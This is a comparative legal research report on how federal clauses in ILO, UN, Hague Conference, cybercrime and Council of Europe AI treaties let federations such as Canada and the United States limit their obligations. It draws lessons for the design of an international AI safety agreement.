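Under Article 19(7) of the ILO Constitution, the federal government decides whether a convention is suitable for federal action under its own constitution. If so, it has the same duties as a unitary state. If it considers the convention wholly or partly a matter for its states or provinces, it must refer the text to them within 18 months of the end of the conference session that adopted it. It must also arrange regular consultations with them, if they agree, and tell the ILO which authorities it approached and what they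 did. Until it ratifies the convention, it must report on request about law and practice in the federation and its states or provinces.

The duties that the ILO places on federations, such as referring a convention to their units, apply before ratification. A federation that ratifies a convention must comply with it fully in every unit, which is why the 1937 ruling left Canada in difficulty. Another member can complain to the ILO's governing body if a federation never refers a convention to its units, but not if a unit considers the convention and rejects it.

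### The 1950 debate at the United Nations

When the United Nations was drafting a covenant on human rights, the United States proposed a similar clause. *Draft Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees* (1951), a memorandum by UN lawyers for the next treaty to raise the question, summarises the debate. Under the American text, a federation would have full duties on matters suitable for federal action. On everything else, the federal government would only have to bring the covenant to the notice of its constituent units, "with favourable recommendation".

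The American delegate said the proposed clause largely followed Article 19(7) of the ILO Constitution. But the ILO clause mainly governs conventions that a federation has not ratified, while the American clause would have applied after ratification. A federation could therefore have become a party to the covenant and, for many of the rights in it, been required only to recommend action to its constituent states.

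Australia supported the United States and pointed out that Australian states were mainly responsible for matters such as capital punishment, court procedure and freedom of speech. Canada argued that any inequality between federations and other countries would be "more apparent than real", because federal governments would press their provinces to act. The Dutch delegate admitted that unitary states would have heavier duties, but considered this a lesser evil than having several federations stay out of the treaty. To reduce the imbalance, the Netherlands suggested that each federation report every year on the progress of each of its units.

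Mexico replied that the clause would give a federation two personalities, one abroad and one at home, and would make it impossible to hold the country accountable. Pakistan thought that a federation should consult its units first and then accept full responsibility, even if that took two or three years. Denmark also preferred a delay, and warned that the clause would probably keep many unitary states from joining. Mexico and Pakistan were federations themselves, so opposition to the clause came from federations as well as unitary states.

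The British delegate accepted that federations needed some allowance but objected to the American wording, which covered whatever "the federal government regards as appropriate" for federal action. Britain argued that this would let a party determine the extent of its own obligations. The delegate added that in most federations the highest court decides such questions. Britain preferred an Indian draft that referred to what the constitution placed under federal jurisdiction. It also wanted federations to report on their constituent units' compliance when another party asked.

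The British objection would be strong against a similar clause in an AI agreement. A government that wanted to protect a successful AI company could declare that overseeing developers was a matter for the states. The Indian wording would make that harder, but other countries would still struggle to check the claim where the constitutional position was uncertain. It was uncertain in Canada, for example, where the Supreme Court split evenly on the labour conventions.

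The General Assembly asked the Commission on Human Rights to study an article that would address federations' constitutional problems while extending the covenant as far as possible to their units. The 1951 Refugee Convention, for which the lawyers had written their memorandum, adopted a compromise. Its Article 41 requires a federal government only to recommend the treaty to its units on subjects within their jurisdiction, but it defines jurisdiction as legislative jurisdiction, as India and Britain had wanted. Any other party can also request a statement of the law and practice in the units.

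### Full application to every unit

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966, ended up with no such allowance for federations. Article 50 extends the covenant to all parts of federal states "without any limitations or exceptions". When the United States ratified it in 1992, it added a statement that state and local governments would implement the covenant on matters within their jurisdiction. The statement specifies which level of government will act, but it does not clearly reduce the country's obligations.

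A complaint to the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, shows how the result can depend on a federation's own constitution. Nicholas Toonen, an Australian campaigner, challenged Tasmania's criminal laws against sex between men, and in 1994 the committee found that they breached the right to privacy. Australia's national government agreed with Toonen, and the national Parliament passed a law that year to protect private sexual conduct between consenting adults. Tasmania repealed the criminal laws in 1997.

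In 1999 the committee found that Ontario discriminated by paying for Catholic schools but not for those of other religions. Canada answered that education was a provincial matter and that Ontario had no plans to change its policy. The committee's findings do not bind governments in the way a court judgment does, so the case ended there. Article 50 allowed the committee to hold both countries responsible, but only the Australian government had both the power to legislate and the will to use it.

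### Joining for some units first

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) drafts treaties on cross-border private disputes, such as those over contracts, inheritance and abducted children. In Canada, the provinces often have jurisdiction over these matters. HCCH's *Memorandum on Federal Clauses* (2001) explained that, without a suitable clause, a federation like Canada might be unable to join a convention until every province supported it. This could cause long delays or keep the country out altogether.

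The extension clause lets a federation declare, when it signs or joins a treaty, that the treaty will apply to all its units or only to those it names. The clause is available where the units have different systems of law on the treaty's subject. The federation can change its declaration at any time, and if it makes none, the treaty covers the whole country.

If Canada joined a treaty for three provinces, Canada itself would be bound by it, but only in those three. HCCH considered this fully consistent with the Vienna Convention's rule on the territory a treaty covers. Canada brought provinces into the Hague child abduction convention this way during the 1980s.

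Some treaties add that a place in a unit not covered by the federation's declaration counts as outside the participating country. Others specify that a reference to residence in a federation means residence in a particular unit. An AI agreement with an extension clause would need both kinds of rule. For example, if its duties depended on where a developer trained a model, it would have to identify the province as well as the country.

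Britain had sought a very similar clause for its colonies in 1950. It wanted to join the human rights covenant for its home territory at once, and for each colony after consulting that colony. India objected that human rights violations were most frequent in the colonies, so the clause would leave out the places that most needed the covenant. The General Assembly rejected the clause and asked the drafters to extend the covenant to all dependent territories.

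The Indian objection is much stronger against an extension clause for AI safety than against one in a convention on inheritance. A province that stays out of an inheritance convention mainly affects people with property or relatives there. The provinces most likely to stay out of an AI safety agreement would be those that hoped to attract data centres, and a dangerous model trained in one of them could harm people anywhere.

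### Joining with a reservation

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), also called the Budapest Convention, allows federations to make a reservation, a statement by which a country limits or changes its duties when it signs or joins a treaty. Chapter II requires parties to criminalize certain acts and give police particular investigative powers, and Chapter III requires them to help each other. Under Article 41, a federation may accept the duties in Chapter II only as far as they are consistent with the basic principles that govern relations between its central government and its units.

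Under the same article, a federation that uses the reservation must still be able to cooperate with other parties under Chapter III. It may not use the reservation to exclude or substantially diminish its duties under Chapter II, and it must provide for broad and effective law enforcement overall. Where the units have jurisdiction and no constitutional duty to legislate, the federal government must inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act.

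The United States made a reservation under Article 41 when it ratified the Convention on Cybercrime in 2006. The State Department had explained in *Senate Treaty Document 108-11* (2003) that the reservation would let the country meet its duties through existing federal law. Without it, the federal government would have had to criminalise a narrow category of conduct that only state law covered, such as an attack on a stand-alone personal computer that did not take place through the internet.

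The American reservation therefore left a small gap. Federal law already covered most computer crime because it crossed state lines or involved national networks, and the states had their own laws on the rest. Much of a frontier developer's work would fall under federal power in the United States for the same reason. A Canadian reservation to an AI agreement could exclude far more, since provinces regulate most business.

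### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024) also contains a federal clause. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU and eleven countries outside the Council, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Mexico and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

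The convention requires parties to keep the use and development of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures to assess and reduce risks, including tests before a system's first use where appropriate, and must consider whether to ban particular uses. Each party must also have at least one independent and impartial body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance.

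These duties apply most firmly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must "address" the risks from other companies and declare whether it will apply the convention's rules to them or take other appropriate measures. Norway chose to apply the rules, and Ukraine chose other measures.

Several exclusions make the convention poorly suited to controlling the most dangerous AI development. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a very large model without coming under the convention, although parties must still exchange relevant information about risks that arise in research. The text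 is unclear on whether a model used only within a company counts as available for use.

Compliance is also fairly easy. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), parties may rely on existing laws, and administrative or non-binding measures can be enough. Each party must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the convention does not provide for international inspectors.

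### The AI convention's federal clause

Article 33 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence lets a federation reserve the right to accept duties only in a way consistent with its division of powers, "provided that this Convention shall apply to the central government". Where a provision falls to constituent units that have no constitutional duty to legislate, the federal government must inform them of it, give a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. Article 34 requires a federation to declare the reservation when it signs or ratifies, and allows no other reservations. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention allowed many more. *Senate Executive Report 109-6* (2005), from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, recommended that the United States join that convention with six reservations and five declarations.

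According to the explanatory report, Article 33 was included because the drafters wanted as many countries as possible to join and recognised that some federal governments lack the constitutional power to perform all the duties. A federation may be unable, for instance, to require its states to adopt the laws that the convention calls for. The report states that any difference in coverage must come from the federation's constitution or from other fundamental principles and practices on the division of powers. This requirement partly answers the British objection of 1950, but the convention does not assign any court or committee to check a federation's claim.

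The drafters cited the cybercrime convention as a precedent but left out its main safeguards. Article 33 of the AI convention does not bar a federation from substantially reducing its duties, and does not require broad and effective action overall. Because the AI convention is strictest about governments' own use of AI, a reservation could matter most for provincial police, hospitals and schools. A federation might run an excellent oversight body for its national ministries but, for a large part of its public sector, only have to encourage its provinces to act.

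It is less clear whether a federation that made no reservation could rely on the second part of Article 33 and merely encourage its units, since that part does not mention the reservation. But no federation would need a reservation if encouragement were always enough, so the second part is probably better read as adding a duty without removing any.

Article 32 might offer another way to leave out a province. It lets a country specify the territories to which the convention applies, as Ukraine did to exclude the areas under Russian occupation. According to the explanatory report, excluding territory without a valid reason is incompatible with the convention, but one example of a valid reason is that different legal systems apply to the matters it covers. A federation could argue that this describes its provinces. Other parties could answer that Article 33 already deals with federations.

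### Who has joined the AI convention

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. According to some websites, it already has them. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) states that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

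On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May. The United Kingdom and Norway had signed but not ratified, and France was not listed as a separate signatory. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more countries had ratified on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

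Four federations have signed the treaty: the United States in September 2024, Canada and Switzerland in early 2025, and Bosnia and Herzegovina in December 2025. None has declared a federal reservation; the only declarations on record are from the EU, Norway and Ukraine. All four can still make the reservation when they ratify. Three other federations, Argentina, Australia and Mexico, took part in the negotiations but have not signed.

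Canada has the strongest reason to use Article 33 because of the 1937 labour conventions ruling. The United States could regulate private developers itself, but Congress could not order state agencies to set up oversight bodies. President Trump's resistance to global AI regulation makes American ratification unlikely for now.

Swiss ratification is further along. Burkhalter reports in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* that the justice ministry is due to prepare draft legislation for public consultation by the end of 2026, and that the convention would apply mainly to public bodies. The Swiss government has wide power to make treaties on cantonal subjects, so it may not need the reservation. But the government's legal study of the convention, BAKOM's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen*, did not examine cantonal or municipal law, so it cannot show how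 much the cantons would have to change.

Germany and Belgium are in a different position because the EU has joined the convention. Article 33 is open only to a "federal State", so the EU could not have used it for the German Länder or the Belgian regions. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's rules to private companies through its AI Act.

### Independent oversight under each clause

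An AI safety agreement could adapt the convention's oversight duty to frontier developers by requiring each party to have a body, independent of ministers and the companies, with the powers, staff and money to supervise them. In a hypothetical case, Canada wants to join, but its Supreme Court has ruled that most of this oversight belongs to the provinces. Ontario is willing to set up a body, but Alberta, where a developer trains its largest models, refuses. The table shows what Canada would have to do under each clause and what the other parties could demand regarding Alberta.

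| Clause | What Canada would owe | What other parties could demand over Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Refer and report (ILO) | Before ratification, referral to the provinces, consultation and reports; after it, oversight everywhere | Before ratification, proof of referral and a report on Alberta's law; after it, an oversight body |
| Extension (Hague conventions) | Full oversight in Ontario and any province Canada adds | Nothing until Canada adds Alberta |
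| Reservation (cybercrime convention) | Oversight within federal powers, effective overall, and cooperation with other parties | Help with requests for evidence, and a challenge if leaving out Alberta substantially weakens Canada's oversight |
| Reservation (AI convention) | Oversight within federal powers, and a favourable opinion to the provinces | Proof that the federal government informed and encouraged Alberta |
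| Full application (human rights covenant) | Oversight in every province | An oversight body, and a remedy if there is none |

Under the ILO clause, Canada would stay outside the agreement, but other governments would learn a good deal about Alberta. The wording the United States proposed in 1950 would let Canada ratify immediately. Canada would then be listed as a party even though nobody was supervising its largest developer, which could mislead other countries more than Canada's absence would.

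An extension clause would make clear which provinces were left out, because Canada would have to name the ones it was joining for. If Ontario were included and its oversight body lacked staff or powers, other parties could hold Canada responsible. But if Alberta were left out, developers in Ontario could avoid oversight by moving their training there. The other parties might respond by treating Alberta as a non-party and refusing to export AI chips for use there. They would struggle to enforce this, because a company could send chips on from Toronto to Calgary without crossing a customs border.

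Under the cybercrime convention's wording, the other parties could argue that an exemption for the province with the largest developer substantially diminished Canada's duties. If the agreement kept the duty to cooperate, they could also ask for evidence held in Alberta, though the federal government might have trouble obtaining it. Under the AI convention's wording, they would have far fewer grounds to object. They could dispute whether the Canadian constitution required the exemption, but a Supreme Court ruling would be a convincing answer.

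Full application would give the other parties the strongest claim, because Alberta's refusal would put Canada in breach. If the breach were serious enough, they might suspend some of their own duties, for example by resuming large training runs. Canada's lawyers would therefore probably advise against ratifying until Alberta agreed or Parliament found another constitutional basis for oversight. Until Canada ratified, the other parties could not demand oversight anywhere in the country, including Ontario.

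## The International Labour Organization's record

The ILO has had a special rule for federations since 1919, so it offers the longest record of how they handle treaties on subjects that their states or provinces control. In labour treaties, as in a possible AI agreement, the national government makes promises about private companies that state or provincial officials may supervise.

### Why federations received a special rule

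At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, a commission under the American union leader Samuel Gompers drafted the ILO's constitution. A British proposal would have required every country to ratify each labour convention within a year unless its legislature rejected it. The American delegates objected that their federal government could not promise this, because the states made most labour law. In 1918, the US Supreme Court had struck down a federal law that barred the products of child labour from interstate trade.

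The commission settled on a weaker duty, requiring all members to put each convention before the national legislature or other competent authority. At the request of the United States, it also let federations with limited power over labour treat a convention as only a recommendation. Some delegates disliked giving federations lighter duties, but they wanted the United States to join. The US Senate then rejected the peace treaty, and the United States stayed out of the ILO until 1934. For the first fifteen years, the rule helped only other federations, such as Canada and Australia.

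The 1919 rule required little of a federal government once it had decided that a convention was a matter for its states. Under the 1946 revision, which took effect on 20 April 1948 (ILO, 2021), even a federation that did not ratify had to raise the convention with its states and report on the result. Other members also had to report more. In its *International Labour Conference Report of Government Delegates on the Thirty-First Session* (1948), the New Zealand government told parliament to expect much fuller reporting duties on both conventions and recommendations.

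### Ratifications by federations and other countries

By 30 June 1948 the ten federations on the ILO's list had ratified an average of 14 conventions out of 79, and the other 55 countries had averaged just under 15. The gap is wider among countries that had ratified at least one convention. Thirteen of the 55 non-federal countries, including Ethiopia, Haiti and Iran, had ratified none, and without them the non-federal average rises to about 19. The Soviet Union was the only federation with no ratifications, and leaving it out raises the federations' average to just under 16.

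Ratification also varied widely among the federations. Mexico had ratified 30 conventions, Yugoslavia 22, Australia 12, Canada 11 and the United States five. Mexico had given its national Congress power over labour law in 1929, whereas Canada's provinces kept most of their power over it. All five American ratifications concerned seafarers, whose work was already a federal matter.

The range is wider today. By the mid-2020s Belgium had ratified more than 100 conventions and Brazil more than 90, while Canada had ratified about 40 and the United States 14. Totals also varied among non-federal countries, from more than 130 in Spain to about 50 in Japan and fewer than 30 in China.

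These totals cannot isolate the effect of federalism, because countries also differ in union strength, wealth and legal traditions. Many former colonies inherited ratifications from the countries that had ruled them. The totals also count a convention on ships' officers the same as one on the right to form a union, and they include conventions that countries later withdrew from.

Canada ratified ILO conventions more readily when its federal government could act alone. By the end of 1968, according to Wanczycki, it had ratified 17 conventions on subjects under exclusive federal authority. On subjects shared with the provinces, it had ratified only six: three in 1935, which led to the Labour Conventions case, and three in the 1960s. The ILO had by then adopted 128 conventions, many of them on working conditions that the provinces regulated. Some of the difference may be due to the conventions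 themselves, since rules for ships' crews tend to be less controversial than rules for unions.

### American ratification policy

The United States left the ILO in 1977 and rejoined in 1980. It then set up a committee of cabinet members, union leaders and employers to oversee its policy there. The committee's rules for ratification appear in a 1988 Senate resolution, quoted in *U.S. Ratification of ILO Core Labor Standards* (2007) by the United States Council for International Business, which represents American employers at the ILO. According to the resolution, the federal government does not intend to use ratification to override what the states do. A panel of government, union and employer lawyers compares each convention with American law, and a convention goes to the Senate only if neither federal nor state law would have to change.

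The policy allows few ratifications. In *Compliance of the United States with International Labor Law*, Weissbrodt and Mason found that the United States had ratified 14 of 189 conventions, including only two of the eight that the ILO then classed as fundamental. The convention on safety in mines qualified. When President Clinton sent it to the Senate, he explained that American law already met its requirements in full (White House 1999), and the United States ratified it in 2001.

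Convention 138, on the minimum age for work, failed. After two years of study, the panel reported in 1991 that compliance would depend partly on "widely varied state laws" and might require the states to change them. Convention 29, on forced labour, restricts private profit from prisoners' work, and the panel found that it conflicted with the states' growing use of private companies to run prisons. Convention 87, on freedom of association, has been before the Senate since President Truman submitted it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association* dates the last action to 27 August 1949.

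Federalism explains only part of this, because much of the conflict is with national law. USCIB lists twelve ways in which Convention 87 would change American law, and only two of them mention the states. Most of the others concern federal statutes on unions, which Congress could amend. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Labor Organization (ILO)* (2015) reports that the panel found that five of the eight fundamental conventions conflicted with both federal and state laws. Congress could also use its commerce power to override most state labour laws for private companies. The main obstacle is therefore political, since employers oppose the changes and no Congress has had enough votes to make them.

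USCIB has an interest in stressing the conflicts because its members would face stricter rules. The US Department of Labor has an interest in claiming the opposite, that American practice already meets or exceeds many ILO standards. Weissbrodt and Mason doubt that claim.

If the United States applied the same policy to AI, it could not ratify anything like the MIRI draft, because neither federal nor state law limits the scale of training. It could not ratify even a modest agreement on incident reporting, since most states do not require frontier developers to report incidents. Negotiators should therefore find out early whether the US government intends to change domestic law for the agreement or only to promise what American law already requires.

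### Canadian ratification practice

After the Labour Conventions case, Canada's federal government adopted a policy of ratifying conventions on subjects it shared with the provinces only once federal and provincial law almost completely matched them. Wanczycki, an official in the federal labour department, described how this worked in the 1960s. Federal and provincial labour ministers and their deputies discussed conventions at their regular meetings, and the department wrote to the provinces about conventions while the ILO was still drafting them. Once every government agreed that its laws complied, the federal government ratified.

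The department also began publishing studies of what each province would have to change. The first covered the ILO's rules on the minimum age for work, and every province could check the description of its own law before publication. This method would suit an AI agreement, because a similar study of provincial powers over data centres, universities and electricity could begin before negotiators had agreed on a text. But it does not guarantee quick ratification, as Canada ratified Convention 138, the ILO's main treaty on the minimum age, 47 years after that first study.

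The table gives the years in which Canada and three other countries ratified three fundamental conventions. Germany's national legislature makes most labour law, and New Zealand is not a federation.

| Convention | Adopted | Canada | Australia | Germany | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87, freedom of association | 1948 | 1972 | 1973 | 1957 | Not ratified |
| 98, collective bargaining | 1949 | 2017 | 1973 | 1956 | 2003 |
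| 138, minimum age | 1973 | 2016 | 2023 | 1976 | Not ratified |

Canada took 24 years to ratify Convention 87, 68 years for Convention 98 and 43 years for Convention 138. Germany took nine, seven and three years. The provinces explain some of Canada's delay. For example, eight of the ten had formally agreed to Convention 87 by 1969, and Canada ratified it three years later. But New Zealand, which has no provinces that could object, took 54 years to ratify Convention 98 and has not ratified the other two.

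Canada eventually relaxed its policy. When Canada ratified Convention 98 in 2017, Ontario still excluded farm workers from its main collective bargaining law, as it does today. Alberta had ended a similar exclusion in 2015, but a new government restored it in 2019. Provincial agreement before ratification therefore did not prevent Alberta from moving away from the convention two years later, and the federal government had no power to stop it.

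### Australia's move to national power

For much of the twentieth century, Australia also waited for its states, generally ratifying conventions on state subjects only when every state agreed and had suitable laws. This was more a political habit than a legal necessity, because the national Parliament could already use its external affairs power to carry out treaties, although the limits of that power were unclear. The Labor government elected in December 1972 ratified Conventions 87 and 98 within three months, which suggests that earlier national governments' reluctance had caused at least part of the delay.

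The High Court's 1983 judgment on the Tasmanian dam removed most of the legal doubt about the national Parliament's power to implement treaties. In 1993 Australia ratified a convention on dismissals, and Parliament relied on it to protect workers whom state law had covered. The High Court upheld most of the national law in 1996. Parliament later based its workplace laws mainly on its power over corporations, and by 2010 every state except Western Australia had transferred its power over private-sector workplaces to the national Parliament. Parliament therefore no longer needs a treaty to regulate most employers.

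A national parliament's power to implement treaties did not always speed up ratification. Australia ratified Convention 138 in 2023, fifty years after its adoption and seven years after Canada, whose Parliament had no comparable power. Australia's federal governments had largely left child employment to the states, whose rules differed. The Australian Parliament's power would help an AI agreement only if the federal government were willing to use it against the states' wishes.

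### Complaints against provinces

The ILO can examine what a province does because it supervises the country's compliance after ratification. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) requires governments to report on the conventions they have ratified and to give copies of the reports to national unions and employers' organisations. Independent lawyers on the Committee of Experts study the reports, and a committee of the annual conference discusses the worst cases. In 1948 the conference committee received 630 of the 763 reports it had requested. New Zealand's delegates recorded the committee's view that the only acceptable ratification is one "to which practical effect is given".

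A union or an employers' association can also formally allege that a country is failing to apply a convention. If the government's answer is unsatisfactory, the ILO's governing body may publish the allegation and the answer. Another country that has ratified the convention, or a delegate to the conference, can file a complaint, and the governing body can appoint a commission of inquiry. Unions can take complaints to the Committee on Freedom of Association, even against countries that have not ratified the relevant conventions.

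Canadian unions have often brought complaints against provinces to that committee. In 2002 British Columbia passed a law that cancelled parts of hospital workers' collective agreements and made it easier to contract out their jobs. The committee criticised the law in 2003, but the province kept it. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down some of the law's provisions for violating the constitutional right to freedom of association, and cited Convention 87 in support.

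Ontario's farm workers had less success. In 2010 the committee asked Canada to ensure that Ontario gave them a proper system of collective bargaining. The Supreme Court upheld Ontario's law the following year, and the province did not change it. In both cases the ILO's finding had an effect only as far as Canadian constitutional law supported it.

These proceedings still reveal a great deal about individual provinces. The federal government passes on the province's defence of its law, and the committee identifies the statute in its published report and explains what is wrong with it. Other countries can then see that Ontario is at fault, although Canada remains responsible.

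The system depends, however, on someone inside the province who knows about the breach and has a reason to complain. Unions do this well in labour law. In AI safety, a developer's staff or a rival company might report a breach, but an unregistered training run may have no witness willing to speak, and the ILO's committees have no inspectors to look for breaches. An AI agreement could copy the ILO's direct route for complaints from private organisations, but it would also need inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

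The ILO has also faced a dispute over whether Convention 87 protects the right to strike. The convention does not mention strikes, but the ILO's Committee of Experts has long interpreted it as protecting them. Employers reject that reading, according to Fasken's *International court confirms a right to strike but leaves open key questions* (2026). The ILO asked the International Court of Justice to settle the question and, as Law of Work's *Backgrounder for Canadians on the Big International Court of Justice* explains, to decide whether the committee had the authority to define the right's scope. On 21 May 2026 the court advised that the convention does cover the right to strike, according to *ICJ ruling on the right to strike is a win for workers*, an article by the Canadian union NUPGE.

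The opinion is not binding, but it will strengthen complaints about provincial limits on strikes. Canada's provinces agreed to Convention 87 around 1970 based on a text that did not mention strikes. Provinces that consented to an AI agreement would face a similar risk if an international body could reinterpret the agreement's duties or lower its training limits. Their consent should therefore state how much the agreement may change before the national government has to ask them again.

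### The 2026 convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's conference adopted Convention 193, on work obtained through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Delegates vote individually, and each country can send two for its government, one for employers and one for workers.

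De Stefano (2026) writes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the convention is the ILO's first to include explicit rights concerning automated systems at work. Platforms must tell workers, before engaging them, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it. They must also explain how far those systems affect working conditions and access to work.

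A worker can request a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work. If an automated decision withholds pay, suspends or deactivates an account, or ends the engagement, the worker can ask for a review "as appropriate". Governments must ensure that platforms appropriately involve humans in these procedures. De Stefano reads this as requiring a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. The text does not say so explicitly, and De Stefano helped the workers' side during the negotiations.

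Employers and unions privately settled the articles on explanations, reviews and responsible use of automated systems, so governments had fewer chances to record how they understood those articles. The conference also ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance. Officials in different provinces could therefore disagree about what counts as enough human involvement.

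Federations voted differently on the convention. Australia and Mexico supported it and Argentina abstained, according to Human Rights Watch. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that Germany voted in favour and India abstained. The American representative, Lorenzo Riboni, opposed it, arguing that overly rigid rules hinder innovation. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu write in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* that critics thought the provisions on automated management went beyond the ILO's mandate, which covers labour and not technology.

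Canada supported the convention, according to Di Trolio's *Canada backs gig worker rights globally while restricting the right to strike* (2026). Its provinces will have to apply most of it, and some have already started. British Columbia introduced rules for ride-hailing and delivery workers in 2024, and an Ontario law on platform work took effect in July 2025. Both require platforms to give reasons when they remove a worker. If the federal government follows its usual practice, it will compare these rules with the convention and press the other provinces to catch up before it ratifies. Australia can move faster because its national Parliament passed a law in 2024 that protects many platform workers from unfair deactivation. In the United States, MacDonald and colleagues expect federal, state and local governments to keep their differing rules, and think ratification is unlikely.

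Article 24 of the convention lets countries implement it through statutes, collective agreements, court decisions or a combination of these, so Canada would not need ten identical provincial laws. But a country that ratifies the convention has to apply it to platforms operating anywhere in its territory, including in any province that refuses to act.

The ILO's rule for federations applies even to those that voted against the convention. A federal government that considers the convention a matter for its states or provinces must refer it to them by mid-December 2027 and report the result to the ILO. The United States might therefore have to report on state laws about automated dismissals under a convention it opposed, unless it decides the whole subject is suitable for federal action.

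## The Hague Conference's record

The treaties of the Hague Conference on Private International Law often determine which country's courts may hear a dispute between people or companies in different countries, and when other countries must enforce the court's decision. Canada has repeatedly used the extension clauses in these treaties to join for some provinces first, while the United States has preferred to wait until all fifty states are ready.

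### The 2007 Child Support Convention in the United States

Suppose a father moves from Ohio to Germany and stops supporting his child. Before the 2007 Child Support Convention, American courts enforced many foreign support orders, but many foreign courts would not enforce American ones without a treaty. The convention obliges its parties to enforce each other's orders and to give free legal help in most child support cases. Each party names a central authority, an office that sends and receives requests.

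The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hague Convention on the International Recovery of Child Support* (2010) called this reciprocity a primary benefit for the United States. About 150,000 of the country's 15 million child support cases were international. The Associated Press (2015) put the total for these cases at about $600 million a year, or roughly $4,000 per case.

The United States was the first country to sign the Hague Conference's child support convention, on 23 November 2007, the day the Conference adopted it. The federal government then had to decide who would carry it out. State agencies collect child support under state law, but the federal government reimburses 66% of their costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Support Enforcement and the Hague Convention* (2016). The states also shared a model statute, the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act,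 under which only one state's order governs a child's support at any time.

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers from every state that drafts model statutes, had written that act. In July 2008 it approved amendments that would put the convention into state law. Battle Robinson, a retired Delaware family court judge who chaired the drafting committee, explained the choice to the US Senate. Judges, lawyers and caseworkers in every state already knew the act, so foreign orders could go through a familiar procedure (Robinson, 2009, *Testimony of Battle R. Robinson*).

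Robinson also admitted that it would be hard to get fifty legislatures to pass nearly identical laws on time, and asked Congress to make adopting the amendments a condition of federal child support money. Congress had done this in 1996 for an earlier version of the act, and every state had adopted that version by 1998. When the commission revised the act in 2001, Congress attached no condition, and only 21 states and the District of Columbia adopted the new text in more than a decade.

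The US Senate consented to the convention on 29 September 2010. The resolution stated that the convention was not self-executing, which the committee wanted on record after *Medellín*. The committee also expected the president not to ratify until every state had adopted the amendments.

Congress took four more years to pass the implementing statute. The House approved bills in 2012 and 2013, the second by 394 votes to 27, but the Senate acted on neither. The provisions passed as part of the Preventing Sex Trafficking and Strengthening Families Act, which became law on 29 September 2014. To keep its federal child support money, each state had to adopt the 2008 text word for word. *United States Ratifies Hague Convention on the International Recovery of Child Support* (2017), a case report from the American Society of International Law, calls this legislation novel because it offered a financial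 incentive rather than changing domestic law directly. The incentive dated from 1996, but Congress was now using it to carry out a treaty.

### Idaho's refusal

The Idaho Senate passed the amendments easily in 2015. State senator Sheryl Nuxoll then testified in the House that they would subject Idaho to Sharia law. The Associated Press reported that none of the countries involved was under Sharia law, though sceptics answered that some informally recognised Sharia courts. The convention also allows a court to refuse an order that is manifestly incompatible with public policy. A House committee rejected the bill by nine votes to eight on the last day of the regular session.

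On 14 April the federal child support office gave the state 60 days to reverse the decision. According to the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* for the new bill, Idaho would otherwise lose over $16 million for its child support programme and probably another $30 million for services such as child care and cash assistance. It would also lose the federal systems for tracing parents, withholding wages and denying passports. The state had collected more than $205 million in child support in 2014. Other states and countries had helped it collect $24.5 million of that, about twice what Idaho had collected for them.

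Governor Butch Otter called a special session for 18 May and proposed adding a section that barred Idaho from enforcing orders incompatible with its own law. Four of the nine opponents changed their votes, and the House passed the bill 49 to 21, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Child Support Bill Passes Idaho House Over Sovereignty Objections* (2015). Otter signed it the next day. By then the complaints were less about Sharia than about federal pressure. Representative Heather Scott, one of the original opponents, compared the choice to having "a gun put to your head", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho Lawmakers Pass Child Support Bill In One Day Special Session* (2015).

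The threat and the concession came together, so it is hard to say which changed the four votes. Read literally, the added section lets Idaho refuse more orders than the convention's public policy exception does, and a refusal outside that exception could put the United States in breach.

When Idaho reversed itself, 28 states had passed the amendments, and all fifty had by early 2016. President Obama signed the instrument of ratification on 30 August, and the United States deposited it on 7 September. The convention entered into force for the country on 1 January 2017, more than nine years after signature. The state legislatures took about 18 months to act once federal money depended on their votes, much less time than Congress had taken to set that condition.

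One committee vote in Idaho could delay the convention for the whole country only because the federal government had decided to wait for every state. The United States used the convention's extension clause to leave out American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and other territories that do not take part in the federal child support programme. It could probably have left out Idaho in the same way.

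To apply this method to an AI agreement, Congress would need a suitable payment to withhold. No federal programme pays states to supervise AI developers, so Congress would have to create one or threaten an unrelated grant, and the Constitution limits how much pressure it may put on states. The method is also slow. Even with $46 million at risk in one small state, the legislatures took more than four times as long as the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for registering chips.

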